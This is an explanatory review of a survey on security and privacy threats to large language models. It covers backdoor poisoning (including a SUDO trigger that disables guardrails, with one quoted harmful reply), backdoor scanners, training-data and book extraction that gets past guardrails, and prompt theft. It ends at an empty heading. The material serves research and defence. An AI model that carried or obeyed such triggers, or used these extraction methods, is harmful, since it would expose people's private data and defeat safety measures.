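# Shang Wang et al.'s Survey of Security and Privacy Threats Unique to Large Language Models

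## What the survey covers and how it sorts threats

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Companies use these models to answer customers, write code and operate other software. The models sometimes repeat private text from their training data, and attackers have found ways to corrupt them or make them give harmful answers. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, reviews the research on these attacks and the defences against them. It was published in March 2026 in the computer science review journal *ACM Computing Surveys*.

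Shang Wang, the first author, works at the University of Technology Sydney, and Tianqing Zhu at the City University of Macau. Their co-authors come from the same two universities, CSIRO (Australia's national science agency) and the University of Illinois at Chicago. They write for researchers looking for open problems and engineers building products on language models. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) posted an earlier version, *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model*, on the preprint server arXiv in June 2024, before the journal publication. In September 2025 they replaced it with a heavily revised text under the final title, with one fewer author.

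### The stages of a model's life

Wang et al. divide a model's life into stages and call each one a threat scenario, because different people can attack the model at each stage. The first is pre-training, in which developers collect more books, web pages, conversations and code than anyone could read and train the network on them. This produces a general-purpose model, which some developers publish for others to download.

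Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that fits the model to a purpose. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples that pair a task, written in ordinary language, with a good answer. In tuning on human preferences, which the authors call alignment tuning, people compare answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Most models learn to refuse harmful requests this way. These refusals, and the filters that developers add to them, are usually called guardrails.

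At deployment, the owner opens the model to users through a website or a programming interface. Many owners add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches an outside collection of documents when a question arrives and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. RAG requires no retraining. The last stage in the scheme is the agent, a model that also has tools, such as a calendar or an email account, and takes several steps towards a goal on its own.

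How much damage an attacker can do depends heavily on access. An attacker with white-box access, such as someone who downloads an open model, has the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and can use them to calculate which change to a prompt would make a wanted answer more likely. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read the replies. The survey also covers people who interfere earlier, namely a contributor who slips altered text into the training data without controlling the training, and a hired trainer who controls all of the training. The June 2024 text is inconsistent about the user who downloads a public model. Wang and colleagues describe this user as a white-box attacker, but their diagram of the same stage shows the user with access only to prompts. In the revision they rename this party the "downstream developer".

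### The sorting scheme

The survey follows nearly the same procedure for each stage. It builds a threat model by naming the parties who might be malicious and stating what each wants and can access, then lists the attacks each party could carry out. A risk counts as a privacy risk if someone obtains information that should stay hidden, and as a security risk if someone changes what the model does. The survey also classifies each risk as either unique to large language models or common to all language models. In the June 2024 text, a diagram then links the risks to attack methods and countermeasures at every stage except fine-tuning, where two tables list attacks and defences separately.

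Poisoning means corrupting a model through the data it learns from, and a backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In data extraction, an attacker gets the model to reproduce text memorised in training. Prompt extraction targets the hidden instructions written by an application's owner. Inference attacks reveal whether a given record was in the training data, or personal attributes of the people behind the data. Reconstruction recovers what a user typed from the model's outputs or internal values, and model extraction copies the model's abilities or settings. An adversarial example is an input with small changes that cause a wrong answer. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the model's guardrails, while prompt injection replaces the instructions the model was meant to follow. Differential privacy, one of the defences, mathematically limits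 how much any one record can affect what a trained model reveals.

The table condenses the June 2024 scheme, with U for unique risks and C for common ones.

| Stage | Malicious party and access | Privacy risks | Security risks | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Contributor of text; developer in control of training; user who downloads the model | Private text in the data (U); data extraction (C) | Toxic text in the data (U); poisoning and backdoors (C) | Clean the data; train with differential privacy; examine or re-tune the model |
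| Fine-tuning | Contributor of some examples; hired trainer in control of the process | As in pre-training and deployment | Poisoned instruction tuning (U); poisoned preference tuning (U); poisoned supervised learning (C) | Screen inputs; repair the model; filter the training examples |
| RAG | Contributor to the documents; user with prompts only | Theft of the documents' contents (U) | Poisoned documents (U) | Clean the documents; rewrite prompts; re-rank or summarise passages |
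| Deployment | User with prompts only | Prompt extraction (U); reconstruction, inference, data and model extraction (C) | Prompt injection and jailbreaks (U); adversarial examples (C) | Check outputs; rewrite prompts; further safety training |
| Agents | User with prompts only; another agent | Leaks from stored conversations and from unauthorised exchanges between agents (U) | Harmful content that spreads between agents (U); jailbreaks and backdoors from earlier stages | Set access permissions; monitor outputs; detect malicious agents |

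### One system, several attackers

The survey gives the example of a customer-service system with a backdoor that makes it answer certain questions with a fraudulent link. A slightly larger invented case covers most of the table. Suppose a furniture retailer downloads an open model, pays a contractor to tune it on old customer chats, and links it to a collection of manuals and returns policies, some from suppliers.

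The company that published the model controlled its pre-training and could have planted a backdoor then. The retailer has the weights but not the training data, so it can only examine the model or tune it further in the hope of weakening the hidden behaviour. The contractor could also plant a backdoor by adding examples in which a question containing a certain phrase gets a reply with a link to a fake payment page. The retailer is better placed to defend against the contractor because it still has the clean chats it supplied and can use them to test or repair the returned model. If the retailer did the tuning itself and bought extra chats, a dishonest seller could alter only part of the data, and the retailer could search the whole set for suspicious examples.

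A supplier never touches the model, but it can write a false passage into a manual in a form that the search software is likely to retrieve. A customer has only the chat window, and might use it to extract the retailer's hidden instructions, another customer's address from the old chats, or an internal document from the collection. If the retailer later lets the assistant issue refunds, the assistant becomes an agent, and a successful attack can move money.

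In this example, the scheme is most useful for showing something a plain list of attack types would hide: two attacks with the same result can call for different defences because the retailer holds different evidence in each case.

### A new weakness, or a new place for an old one

A backdoor from the publisher and one from the contractor would look identical to the retailer's customers, and the survey's diagrams of the two attacks even use the same trigger, the meaningless letters "cf". Yet Wang and colleagues class the first as common and the second as unique, because the second depends on instruction tuning, which earlier, smaller models did not go through. In this case, "unique" means that an old weakness appears at a new stage of training.

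The June 2024 text also uses the label "unique" inconsistently. The introduction illustrates unique privacy risks with an experiment in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced email addresses from its training data. The deployment chapter lists the same experiment among the risks common to all language models.

The revision makes the problem worse in one respect by adding another supposedly unique risk, the poisoning of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. This method uses less computation because it trains a small additional component and leaves most of the model's weights unchanged. Part of the evidence comes from attacks on BERT, a Google model from 2018. But Wang and colleagues class BERT as a traditional language model, with far fewer than the billion parameters they require of a large one, so by their own definition an attack that works on BERT cannot be unique to large language models.

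The case for calling threats unique to large language models is stronger at deployment. Prompt injection depends on a model that receives instructions in ordinary language, mixed with the text it processes. An older program that sorted film reviews into positive and negative had no such instructions for an attacker to override. Jailbreaks likewise require a model with guardrails. However, Wang and colleagues trace some jailbreak methods to adversarial examples, an older kind of attack that they list as a common risk.

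An old weakness still matters to defenders when it appears in a new place. Researchers designed many existing backdoor defences for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Wang and colleagues point out that these defences do not fit models with free-form inputs and outputs. The label "unique" is therefore a more reliable sign that an old defence may fail than of where the weakness comes from.

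### From five scenarios to four

The June 2024 text has five scenarios and 175 references. The published abstract names four scenarios, without RAG, and according to Gunnar Wolf's review, the journal article has 36 pages and 151 references. In the revision, Wang and colleagues treat RAG as one of several ways to improve a deployed model, alongside in-context learning, in which the prompt contains worked examples. Few engineers would object, since a document collection is part of a deployed system. However, the old RAG chapter considered both malicious users and contributors who tamper with the documents, while the revised overview of deployment considers only a black-box attacker who works through prompts. It therefore doesn't cover the furniture supplier with the doctored manual.

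Other changes clearly improve the survey. It now describes how the papers were chosen. Wang et al. searched Google Scholar, arXiv and IEEE Xplore for work from 2021 to 2025, then prioritised highly cited papers and leading conferences and journals. They also compare defences in tables that list each method's requirements for the defender, suitable models and main drawback. The tables' star ratings for effectiveness are harder to use. For example, one method for filtering personal details out of training text has three stars, even though the comment "It is easily bypassed" appears in the same row.

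At the end of the June 2024 text, the authors discuss federated learning (joint training by parties who keep their data to themselves), watermarking and machine unlearning. In the revision, they drop federated learning and also present unlearning earlier, as a defence in pre-training. Their own entry in the revised comparison table is dated May 2025, ten months before the journal issue. They describe DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, as among the most advanced to date.

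### How new the survey is

Both versions contain a table comparing the survey with others. In June 2024, Wang and colleagues compared their survey with eleven others and gave their own a tick in every column. None of the eleven received a tick for threat models or agents, and only one did for RAG. But the columns follow the survey's own contents, so it was certain to receive every tick. It would not have received one for hallucination (confident false statements by a model), which Wang and colleagues expressly set aside.

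The dates in the accompanying text are also wrong. The authors describe the eleven surveys as "published since June 2024", although three date from 2023 and most of the rest from the first months of 2024. The revision makes the same mistake, listing ten surveys "since May 2025" that date from August 2023 to April 2025. The authors evidently mean "up to" in both places. The revised table adds a column for empirical analysis, and again only their own survey gets the tick. In the chapters on pre-training and fine-tuning, this analysis amounts to collecting results from other people's experiments and rating the methods.

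The closest comparable survey is *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025), which covered the same two subjects in the same journal nine months earlier and has become one of the most cited papers in its field. According to Wang and colleagues, it covers fine-tuning and deployment but not pre-training, RAG or agents, which makes the newer survey broader. Other surveys also organize threats by life-cycle stage. De Maio, Di Gisi and colleagues (2025) did so in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, which was in print by October 2025, and other reviewers have extended the sequence to data preparation and commercial release. He and Zhu, with others from the same research group, wrote an entire survey on agents, which this one covers in a chapter.

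The claim to novelty was therefore reasonable for a preprint in June 2024 but weak by March 2026. The survey still stands out because it states, for each stage, who the attacker is, what access they have, and what a defender can do.

Wolf read the article to understand the area better and wrote that it "completely fulfilled my expectations". Wolf found the prose easy to read and the tables, diagrams and sample attacks helpful, though some of the samples seemed "a bit simplistic". Wolf also found the explanations of individual attacks rather shallow and was often unsure of having understood them, but attributed this to the format of a review article. The criticism of the explanations is fair. For instance, the survey illustrates data extraction with an imagined training record that contains Bob's email address and a model that completes the words "Bob's email is" with that address. The example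 makes the idea clear, but it doesn't show how many prompts an attacker would need or how often a real model would reveal the address.

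## Hidden triggers planted through training data

The furniture retailer's contractor adds a few examples to the training data that pair a trigger, such as the letters "cf", with a planted reply, and leaves the ordinary customer chats unchanged. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit both kinds of example, so the model learns to give the planted reply when the trigger appears and to answer as usual when it doesn't.

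Ordinary testing covers only the second half of that condition. The retailer would try the returned model on questions like the ones its customers ask, and none of them would contain "cf". The retailer would also have no realistic chance of guessing the trigger, because language models read text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 125 trillion three-token sequences. The trigger doesn't have to look odd, either. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that use a writing style as the trigger. They also describe attacks in which someone who controls the model edits its weights directly and needs very little training data.

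### Reversed human feedback

Preference tuning gives an attacker a less direct route, because annotators compare answers but don't write them. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, worked out how a dishonest annotator could still plant a backdoor. The annotator writes a harmful request, adds the trigger word SUDO at the end, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one.

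Let r(p, x) be the reward model's score for answer x to prompt p. From honest labels, the model learns that r(p, harmless) > r(p, harmful). The poisoned labels reverse this preference only when the prompt contains the trigger word SUDO, so that r(p + SUDO, harmful) > r(p + SUDO, harmless). Reinforcement learning then rewards the language model for harmful answers whenever SUDO appears. If the language model extends this to requests it never saw in training, adding SUDO to a prompt disables its guardrails entirely.

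Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack with Anthropic's public preference data and Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They added SUDO to a random share of the conversations rated for harmlessness and swapped the labels. The table gives their results for the smaller reward model. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the harmless answer scored higher.

| Share of data poisoned | Accuracy without SUDO | Accuracy with SUDO | Backdoor in the final language model |
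|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes |

The second column shows why a normal test would miss the attack. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to mislead the reward model, but the backdoor reached the language model only at 5%, or roughly 2,100 conversations, for both model sizes. At that level, Rando and Tramèr asked the larger model whether to run over a person who was blocking the car. Without the trigger, the response was a request to repeat the question, but adding the trigger produced "Yes! That's the only way to get them out of the way."

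With 3% of the data poisoned, the attack worked only if the reinforcement learning ran for a second pass or the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder. Rando and Tramèr think the second stage resists poisoning partly because the annotator supplies only the prompts in that stage, while the model writes the answers and the reward model scores them. They call the process "surprisingly robust" and suspect that poisoning 5% is impractical for a real attacker. The 5% figure also assumes that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages and never checks the labels.

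The June 2024 survey reports that the attack works but omits the poisoning rate and this finding of robustness. Its diagram shows the attacker as a hired trainer who controls the whole process, although a later paragraph also lists it as an attack by data contributors. A hired trainer can poison as much of the data as the attack needs, so the 5% threshold protects a developer only against annotators.

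### Poisoned instructions and slanted preferences

The survey gives figures for two related attacks, and both need qualification. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) did plant a trigger with 100 examples, but in a training set of about 5,000. They taught models built on Google's T5 to treat any text that mentions James Bond as positive. On thirteen classification tasks absent from the training, a poisoned model with 3 billion parameters labelled 92.8% of negative texts as positive when they mentioned James Bond, without losing accuracy on other texts.

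Those examples had false labels, which a careful reader might notice. The error rate was still 55.6% with 100 correctly labelled examples, chosen because they mention James Bond often and sound barely positive.

Wang and colleagues add that larger models were more vulnerable. This is true of the James Bond test, in which the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as one with 770 million. In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model answer badly on any task when the trigger appeared. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was affected least, and its scores fell by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest.

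The survey's other figure for poisoning is 5% of preference data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, in a favourable or hostile tone. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs to one preference dataset (1%) and 2,000 to a smaller one (4.6%), so the survey's figure is the top of the range. The resulting reward models usually scored the planted answers above the ones people had originally chosen. A single round of tuning then doubled the frequency of such answers in most experiments.

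Wang and colleagues list this attack as having a fixed trigger, but Baumgärtner and colleagues state that it uses no trigger word. The model favours Coca Cola with every user, so this is poisoning without a backdoor, and a tester could notice it by counting mentions of the company. The poisoned training pairs are harder to spot because they closely resemble the genuine ones. Using separate data for the reward model and the language model weakened the attack.

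### Outsiders and pre-training

The survey accepts that someone who only supplies fine-tuning data can plant a backdoor, but it attributes pre-training backdoors to a malicious developer who controls the training. Outside contributors to pre-training data supply only private or toxic text in its account. The survey defines toxic text as disrespectful language, including illegal and offensive material.

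The survey calls these contributors malicious, yet it also describes toxic text as inevitable in a collection too large to check, and cites a toxic share of 0.2% for Llama 2's training documents. Such text can get in without an attacker, since people post insults and bomb recipes for their own reasons. Developers can delete toxic passages or have another model paraphrase them, though Wang and colleagues warn that overly aggressive detection makes the model worse.

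Anyone who can publish text on the web can plant a trigger there. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how much text this would take. The paper, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, came out in October 2025, sixteen months after the June 2024 version of the survey. The threat was already known, and the paper cites a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

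The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The main runs used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

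The researchers tested the attack by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged writing. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens (420,000 of 260 billion) and 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

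Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. One previous experiment used 0.1%. At that rate, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 155,000 documents of the same length, which would be much harder for one person to place on the web.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the second case, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Rando and Tramèr had drawn the opposite conclusion, that the poisoned share matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. Rando co-wrote both papers, and their conclusions may both be right because they cover different kinds of training. In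 pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates the planted text directly, whereas in reinforcement learning the planted preference has to pass through the reward model. Souly and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning.

The result is strong evidence about how many documents a backdoor needs, but much weaker evidence about the harm it could do. The team chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because they could measure it in a model straight after pre-training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the tuning that turns such a model into an assistant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters or for more dangerous behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The researchers also placed the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real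 attacker would have to get them collected and past any filters, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. Still, the survey's threat model for pre-training is too narrow, because an attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training.

### Defences and what they require

Wang and colleagues sort backdoor defences into three groups and rate how resource-intensive each method is. The last column of the table shows the access each method needs, based on their statements and on what the method clearly requires to run.

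| Defence | How it works | Cost rating | What the defender must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking inputs | Disturb, shuffle or rewrite a prompt to expose or break a trigger | Low | The incoming prompts and a running model |
| Examining or repairing the model | Reconstruct possible triggers, or retrain on clean examples | Medium to high | Usually the weights, often clean examples as well |
| Filtering training data | Cluster the examples, or find words with an unusually strong effect on the output | Low to medium | The full training data |

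Checking inputs takes few resources, and the retailer could do it without knowing who had tampered with the model. These checks work best against unusual triggers. One method uses GPT-2 to flag words with abnormally high perplexity, which would catch "cf" but probably not "James Bond". Paraphrasing a prompt is also less effective when the trigger is a topic, because the topic remains.

Repairing a backdoored model is less certain to work than the table suggests. The survey lists stopping training early as a remedy for a downloaded model, but only the person training the model can do that. Further tuning may not remove the backdoor either. Microsoft (2026) recounts that Anthropic deliberately planted backdoors in test models and found that a range of safety training methods failed to remove them.

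The cost ratings also don't reflect how much good data a filter discards. Wang and colleagues mention a filter from Wan and colleagues that deletes the examples a model fits worst. In the original test, the defenders had to discard 6.3% of the training set to remove half of the poisoned examples. Retraining on the rest cut the error rate on texts mentioning James Bond to 35.2% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 points. After six passes over the data instead of two, the model had learned the poisoned examples so well that the filter would have had to discard 53.2% of the set to remove the same share.

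The survey gives four reasons why defences remain weak. Large models are hard to explain, which obscures the cause of a backdoor. Their size makes their internals hard to analyse. Defences need a lot of computing power, and the ones designed for classifiers don't suit free-form text. The first two reasons are nearly the same, and the list omits the more basic problem that someone who downloads a model usually knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour.

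### Searching open models for triggers

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner designed for a defender in that position. The scanner first prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat. Backdoored models tend to respond with fragments of the poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for suspicious strings in these fragments and tests them on the model. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much more predictable. An approximate trigger often works as well, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string.

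The scanner needs the model's weights but no training data, and Microsoft tested it on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, like the contractor's link to a fake payment page, and has more difficulty when the output varies. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models that had learned to write insecure code. Microsoft warns that it may also miss triggers that an owner plants as a fingerprint to identify the model.

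Another scanner, BAIT, searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. In a backdoored model with a fixed reply, the first token of that reply tends to make the model produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a starting point and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns abnormally high probability. This takes tens of thousands of trials instead of trillions. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, credits BAIT with winning both of its language-model rounds.

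Triggers based on meaning are a bigger problem. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, then drew 512 unprompted samples from the model to see whether it would leak the trigger. Only one was related to the backdoor. This tested only the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger of this kind, and succeeded in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

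In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far, building about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that optimise a prompt to produce that behaviour found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

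A simpler method tried candidates one by one from a list of about 24,000 random tokens, to which the researchers had added the real trigger. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. This shows that a defender can recognise a trigger that is already on the list, which is much easier than finding an unknown phrase. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably exposes every backdoor, though they consider unusual weakness to jailbreaks a useful warning sign.

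*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) reports a way to look for triggers without running the suspect model. A statistic computed from the weights picked out part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters. Khilar then trained eight models to evade the test, and the trigger no longer came first in the overall ranking, although traces remained in parts of the weights. The retailer's contractor could evade the test the same way because it controls the training, but someone who only posts documents on the web could not.

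## Private data that leaks from a model, and the survey's three research directions

A model can contain private text even if nobody has planted anything in it. During pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights to make the actual next token in the training text more probable. General knowledge of English is little help in predicting a rare string such as an email address, so a model can only predict it well by memorising it. In the survey's example, a model that has memorised Bob's record gives a high probability to the first token of his address after the words "Bob's email is", then to each later token until the address is complete.

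### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

The example assumes an attacker who knows how the record begins. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that an attacker doesn't need to know this. They generated three sets of 200,000 samples from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Two sets started from an empty prompt and the third from a few words of arbitrary web text.

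Most of the output was not memorised, so the researchers ranked the samples using six measures meant to identify memorised text. The best measure compared GPT-2's perplexity on a sample with how much an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it. Repetitive text is easy to predict and to compress, but a phone number that GPT-2 predicts with confidence and the program can't compress has probably been memorised.

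The team checked 100 samples from each of the 18 rankings, first by searching the web and then, with OpenAI's help, by checking the training data. Of these 1,800 samples, 604 were memorised. In the best ranking, 67% were. Contact details appeared in 32 of the memorised samples, and half of those 32 contained details of private individuals. Some memorised strings came from a single web page, although that page might repeat them many times.

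Carlini and colleagues collected whatever text GPT-2 produced and did not target anyone, though the survey says they crafted prefixes to draw out sensitive information. Their figures therefore show that GPT-2 leaked personal data, but not how likely it was to leak a particular person's.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between discoverable and extractable passages, which the Bob example does not. A passage is discoverable if the model completes it when given the true preceding text. It is extractable if an attacker without the training data can find some prompt that produces it. In a sample of text from the training data of GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 5,010 passages were discoverable. The attack recovered 1,799 of those, along with 618 that were not discoverable.

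ChatGPT at first seemed much safer. When the team adapted the same attack to it, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to a passage of 50 or more tokens copied from the web. The researchers then found an unusual input that made the model drop its conversational style and continue raw text. For $200 they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, which they confirmed against nine terabytes of web text. The longest was over 4,000 characters, and the output included personal details of dozens of people. Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI in August 2023. The attack didn't work on the other commercial models they tried, but it showed that tuning ChatGPT to behave well had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

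### Whole books

Later researchers turned to books, partly because of copyright lawsuits. Books also make memorisation easy to measure, since anyone can compare the output with the printed text.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 open models. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

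p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if every correct token has a probability of 90%, p is only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. In a novel published after the models' training, only standard copyright text and popular quotations came near this threshold.

Most models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it reproduced almost the whole text. An average would have obscured this, because the model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages across the collection that included these books.

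Commercial models have guardrails against such copying, but *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports getting past them in August and September 2025. Counting only long, nearly exact passages, the team recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok produced the text without any attempt to bypass their guardrails. The experiments covered eleven books still in copyright, and most recovered 10% or less.

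A third study made a larger claim, which has drawn strong criticism. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave the models summaries of books not used in the fine-tuning. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

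The percentages count any match of five consecutive words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that five words can easily match by chance, and that the summaries may reveal some of the wording. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Nasr and colleagues found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens between news articles and older web text, and doubled that length to be safe.

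Cooper also faults the paper for lacking control experiments, but Liu and colleagues report two, which put the chance level well below their results. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored only 7.36% on average, so the summaries alone can't explain the high scores. Still, when the models were tuned on Murakami, 76.6% of the matched words came from runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% from runs of 50 or more. The headline percentages are therefore an unreliable measure of memorisation. The long passages, which Cooper accepts as genuine, are better evidence, and in GPT-4o they cover 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

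These studies give little evidence about whether a model would leak Bob's address. The books that leaked most are famous, and copies and quotations of them probably recur throughout the training data, whereas Bob's address may occur only once.

### Other ways to expose private information

In the furniture retailer's case, an attacker using membership inference would learn only whether a particular customer chat was used to tune the assistant. But if a hospital had tuned a model on the records of patients with one illness, the same attack would reveal a patient's diagnosis. Attribute inference reveals a characteristic, such as a customer's income, without necessarily recovering any text.

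In prompt theft, an attacker tries to extract the retailer's hidden instructions, which are part of the model's input and not its training data. The survey cites a test of 11 models in which most such attacks worked. A rival can also steal a model's abilities by sending it many questions and training another model on the replies. If the model uses RAG, an attacker can write prompts that make the search software fetch a confidential file and the model repeat it. The retailer can stop this leak by deleting the file from the collection, but it has no similarly simple way to delete a memorised chat from the model's weights.

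The survey wrongly classifies *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) as a study of attribute inference, which it defines as finding out characteristics of the training data. Staab and colleagues studied what models could infer from text they were shown. They collected comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked nine models to guess eight characteristics of the writers, including location, age and income. At best, the first guess was correct about 85% of the time. In one example, a writer complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 identified the city as Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre.

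Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the comments and found only a few common web addresses and quotations. Mistaking inference from a prompt for memorisation matters because the two problems need different defences. Cleaning the training data can't protect someone whose posts an attacker pastes into the prompt. Commercial anonymisation tools also did poorly, since they left in clues such as regional slang.

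### Removing duplicates and adding noise

The survey recommends removing duplicates from the training data, because models are far more likely to repeat text that appears in it many times. This helps, but it doesn't prevent memorisation. GPT-2 still memorised some text, although OpenAI had removed duplicate pages before training it. Nasr and colleagues compared two sizes of the open model Pythia, each trained with and without duplicates. In a billion tokens of output, the versions trained without duplicates produced a slightly larger number of distinct memorised passages.

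Differential privacy offers a guarantee instead. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in a single record. A training method M, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ are small, training gives nearly the same range of results with or without Bob's record, so nobody can learn much about Bob by studying the model. A larger ε means weaker protection, and δ allows a very small probability that the limit set by ε fails.

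Developers usually achieve this by changing the training step. Each record in a batch of B records produces a gradient gᵢ, a list of numbers showing how the weights should change to fit that record better. Ordinary training averages these gradients. The private method first shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C, so that no record can have an unusually large effect, and then adds random noise in proportion to C:

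update = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

The noise hides the contribution of any one record, while patterns shared by thousands of records still come through.

*VaultGemma* (2025), by Google's VaultGemma Team, describes a 1-billion-parameter model pre-trained entirely this way. The guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Apart from the tiny δ, adding or removing one record can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e², or about 7.4. The team tested about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model showed some. The table shows the loss in quality on three standard tests, where higher scores are better.

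| Model | Easy science questions (ARC-E) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.78 | 39.09 | 11.24 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.34 | 61.04 | 39.75 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.10 | 47.91 | 6.00 |

The VaultGemma team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may be due to VaultGemma's older training recipe rather than the privacy protection.

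The guarantee also applies only to a single record, which here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the same document could enter the training data up to seven times. For seven copies of a sequence, the limit weakens from e² to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is too loose to be of much use. Duplicates therefore still need to be removed.

The survey also describes methods that apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. These would protect the retailer's customer chats but, as the VaultGemma Team points out, not text the model memorised in pre-training.

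### Unlearning

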